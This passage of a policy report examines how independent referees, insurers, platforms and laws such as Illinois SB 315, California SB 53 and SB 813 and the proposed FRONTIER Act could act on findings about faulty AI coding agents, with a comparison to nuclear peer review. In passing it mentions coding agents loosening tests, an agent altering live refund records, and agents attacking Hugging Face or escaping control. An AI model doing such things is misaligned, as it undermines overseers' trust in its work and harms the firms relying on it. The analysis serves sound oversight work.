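The number of alarms is also a poor basis for comparing vendors. If vendor B's agent had no serious faults in 10,000 sessions, the same check would still raise about 100 alarms, give or take 20. A headline about A's 109 alarms would be accurate but would hardly help customers choose between the two agents.

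### How sure the referee needs to be

The referee could run a second check on the 109 flagged sessions. If that check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about eight of the nine real faults and one of the 100 false alarms. About 89% of the confirmed alarms would be real. But if the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 14% would be real. Models from different vendors often make the same mistakes, so asking a second model may not be enough. A database log is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the session record. A person could also read all 109 records in about 27 hours, at 15 minutes each.

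How sure the referee or the firm needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let q be the chance that a finding is true, H the harm that acting on it prevents if it is true, and W the cost of acting if it is false. Acting is worthwhile when qH is greater than (1 − q)W, which means

q > W/(H + W)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that wrongly blocking a change wastes half an hour of a programmer's time, worth $40, and that rightly blocking one saves the payment firm $2,000. The firm should then block the change if the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being real, so an unconfirmed alarm with an 8% chance is enough. Wrongly suspending A's agent for a week would cost $32,000 if 200 programmers each lost two hours. If rightly suspending it would prevent $50,000 of harm, the firm needs to be at least 39% sure, so it should confirm the alarm first.

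The rule works well for the firm because it bears both costs, but less well for a platform that sells its own agent. If GitHub wrongly removed A's agent, A and its customers would bear most of the cost, while GitHub's Copilot would gain some of the business. GitHub might therefore act on weaker evidence than it should, so A needs a way to challenge the decision.

### Reply and appeal

Before the referee publishes a finding, A should see the evidence and have a fixed time to answer, perhaps the seven days that the database benchmark council allows. A may know something the referee doesn't, such as that the payment firm gave the agent permission to use the live database, or that a programmer made the change by hand while the agent was running. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions. A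 could therefore dispute a date, a version number or the cause of a database change, but it couldn't demand a softer summary.

A could also use the seven days to quietly fix the fault and then report that nobody can reproduce it. To prevent this, the referee should save the session record, the database log and the version numbers before it contacts A. The finding would then apply to the tested version, and A could ask for a separate test of the fix.

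If A still disagrees, it should be able to appeal to people who didn't make the original finding and have no stake in any vendor. That excludes B, even if B supplied the evidence. B could misuse the process by filing dozens of weak complaints that A has to answer. The referee could discourage this by publishing how many of each vendor's complaints it has confirmed.

The referee also has to decide whether the consequences of a finding apply during an appeal. If every appeal suspends them, A can delay them by appealing, but if none does, A may permanently lose customers to B over a mistaken finding. A reasonable compromise is to let each customer act on the finding immediately, and to delay measures that affect the whole market unless the fault is likely to cause serious harm in the meantime.

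### From a blocked change to official action

| Consequence | Who can impose it today | Evidence needed today | Evidence it ought to have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block one change or command | The firm | Whatever its own rule specifies | One alarm or failed test |
| Suspend the agent in one firm | The firm | Its own judgment | A violation confirmed by a second record |
| Remove the agent from a platform or approved list | The platform, or the buyer that keeps the list | Its own judgment, within its contracts and competition law | Repeated violations on the current version, A's reply, and an appeal |
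| Change insurance terms | The customer's or vendor's insurer | The insurer's own judgment, within the policy and insurance law | Confirmed fault rates and records of past losses |
| Take official action | A regulator, attorney general or court with authority over the case | Evidence that someone broke a particular legal duty | The same, with a hearing |

The payment firm can take the first two steps without a referee. It has to suspend A's agent on programmers' own machines as well as on GitHub. The firm may have to keep paying for the subscriptions unless its contract lets it stop after a confirmed violation.

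Removing A from a platform would resemble the browser makers' withdrawal of trust from Symantec, and A's customers would also need time to switch. A large buyer can do something similar on a smaller scale by dropping A from its own approved list. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, with especially strict rules for uses such as health and defense. A government buyer has no competing agent to sell, so A would have less reason to suspect its motives than GitHub's.

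An insurer can respond more gradually. Suppose a confirmed fault in A's agent raises the payment firm's yearly chance of a $2 million loss from 1% to 2%. The expected yearly loss rises from $20,000 to $40,000, so the insurer can raise the annual premium by about $20,000. The firm can then decide whether A's agent is worth the extra cost, or it can demand that A fix the fault. The insurer also has a reason to get the facts right, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk and customers if it overestimates it.

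One bad update to a popular agent could cause losses at thousands of insured firms in the same week. An insurer that expects 50 separate claims a year might receive hundreds at once, so it may exclude such losses altogether. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, so that companies know whether they have cover.

Insurers also lack evidence. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that a market for insuring the most advanced AI is hard to build today because insurers have no trusted outside way to judge catastrophic risks. Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for independent verifiers, so he has an interest in this conclusion. For ordinary losses from coding agents, an insurer could start with its customers' claims and session records.

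### How nuclear operators review one another

American nuclear operators combine peer review with pressure from an insurer and a regulator. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant. The team includes staff on loan from other operators, who watch people at work and look for weaknesses. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It shares the grades privately among the industry's chief executives, so a bad grade embarrasses a company in front of its peers.

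The operators accepted this because they feared that another serious accident could turn the public and the government against all of them. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this idea. The operators also share some of the cost of a disaster. If the damage exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, federal law requires the owners of all reactors to contribute, and the maximum contribution is more than $100 million per reactor.

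INPO can't close a plant, but others can act on poor performance. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine an operator or order it to shut down a reactor.

Rees describes how this worked at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had privately criticized the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987, the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the chief executive and the president left in 1988. INPO had identified the problem early, but it had much more influence after the regulator closed the plant.

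American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. They produced under 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it reviewed every plant, so researchers have no comparison group. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. In 2012, the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and consolidation had raised output by about 10%.

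INPO doesn't publish its plant evaluations. Its supporters argue that staff speak more openly when their criticism won't appear in a newspaper. Critics reply that people who live near a plant can't find out its grade or judge whether INPO is too lenient. The Critical Mass Energy Project sued for INPO reports that the commission held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could keep them confidential, partly because operators might otherwise stop sharing such material. Secrecy also makes failures harder to understand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid in one place. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the commission had caught it.

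Vendors of coding agents have less reason to help one another than nuclear operators had. Most electric utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so a bad grade for one didn't win customers for another. In the payoff model, g was close to zero, and each operator stood to lose a great deal from another's accident. But vendor B can gain customers when vendor A's agent fails.

Vendors could copy INPO's private reviews to help one another find faults, but private grades alone would not help the payment firm choose an agent. If insurers used the grades to set premiums, as Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited does with INPO's, a vendor with a bad grade would have a financial reason to improve even if the public never saw the grade.

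### Audit and reporting law in December 2026

American lawmakers have concentrated on the companies that train the most powerful models, and on catastrophes much larger than a damaged refunds database.

| Measure | Does it reach coding agents in use? | Does it require an independent examiner? | What force does a bad finding have? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only through the model and catastrophic risks | Yes, a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | The attorney general can use it to seek penalties |
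| California SB 53 | Only through the model and catastrophic risks | No | None of its own; the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches |
| California SB 813 | Possibly, if someone hires a verifier | No | None of its own, though an audit can be evidence in court |
| California AB 1405 | Only where an audit falls under its definition | No, but it regulates auditors | None against the vendor |
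| EU AI Act | Mainly through the model | Not for large developers' models | Officials can act on it |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Only through the model and catastrophic risks | Yes | It could lead to an emergency order |
| White House Accord | Not specifically | Companies promise to use one | No legal force |

Of the three states that regulate large AI developers, Illinois, California and New York, only Illinois requires an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but audits begin a year later. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A vendor that builds its agent on a rented model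 is outside the audit rule.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes several protections that a referee of coding agents would want. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows.

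But the audit covers the developer's compliance with its own safety framework and other duties under the same section of the law. The auditor doesn't have to measure how often a coding agent loosens tests. Huo reported in autumn 2026 that no law required outside evaluations of AI models. This is consistent with the Illinois law, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures without testing its model.

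A bad audit also carries no automatic penalty. If the auditor finds that A ignored its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The payment firm can't sue under the act. A $1 million penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue, so bad publicity may matter more.

Under the act, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Suppose A's agent damaged records at 1,000 firms and cost each $500,000. The total would be $500 million, half the threshold, even if a court treated it all as one incident. The model would also have to do one of several listed things, such as escape its user's control or carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

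Reporting rules are similarly narrow. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the July attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, because the law defines critical safety incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. If an attack by hundreds of agents on another company falls outside the rule, so does a coding agent that alters 40 refund records.

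Freedman and Hadfield point out that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic found its own cases months later, when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's announcement. A reporting deadline wouldn't have helped before then, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

Illinois also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers disclosures to state and federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, so an engineer who told METR about a problem might have to rely on other laws or a contract.

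SB 813, one of two more laws California approved on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for recognizing independent verification organizations, which assess the risks of AI systems and models. Nobody has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the recognized standards is relevant but not conclusive.

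Despite this weakness, SB 813 could be more useful to the payment firm than the Illinois law. The bill covers AI systems as well as models, sets no minimum amount of computing power, and requires the agency to consider how verifiers assess systems in operation. The firm or vendor A could ask a recognized verifier to examine the agent in the refunds module. The verifier may accept payment from A at market rates, though, which leaves the conflict of interest that the Gujarat reform tried to remove.

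An early version of SB 813 would have given findings more force by letting private certifiers withdraw a model's certification, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued the developer of a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. A developer that lost its certificate would have lost that protection too. But the protection would also have given developers a strong reason to seek lenient certifiers, and it would have made it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win in court. Lawmakers dropped both provisions.

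The other California law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit must register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines such an audit as one that assesses controls necessary for compliance with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a voluntary check of how often an agent loosens tests would probably not count. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register and refer their cases to the attorney general. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward, which would have protected better against evaluators who hope to work for a vendor.

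Huo reports that Europe's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them. The European Commission can itself evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, fine the provider, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. A referee's report could prompt the Commission to investigate, but the Commission would have to establish a breach or a serious risk itself. These powers concern the model, so they fit a fault in A's training better than a badly designed permission setting in A's harness.

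The White House Accord is only a voluntary pledge, so it creates no legal penalty for a company that ignores its evaluator's findings.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would give an examiner's finding the most direct legal effect. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed verifier that could access unredacted records at any time. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict or suspend the model.

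The bill also gives the developer a way to respond. The Secretary would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could act at once if the danger left no time for that. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A referee of coding agents could also use quick temporary measures followed by a hearing, though its cases would be much smaller.

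The bill's list of reportable incidents includes loss of control of a model, and the summary doesn't require that anyone be hurt, so the bill might have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was seeking additional language on containing AI systems and a committee vote in September. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

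Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the direction of federal AI policy is still unclear and that states may move faster. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing their own audit and reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks, and the summary lists the Illinois law and SB 53 among its targets. States could still regulate how companies use AI and set rules for what state agencies buy. For example, a state could refuse to buy any coding agent that an independent referee hadn't tested.
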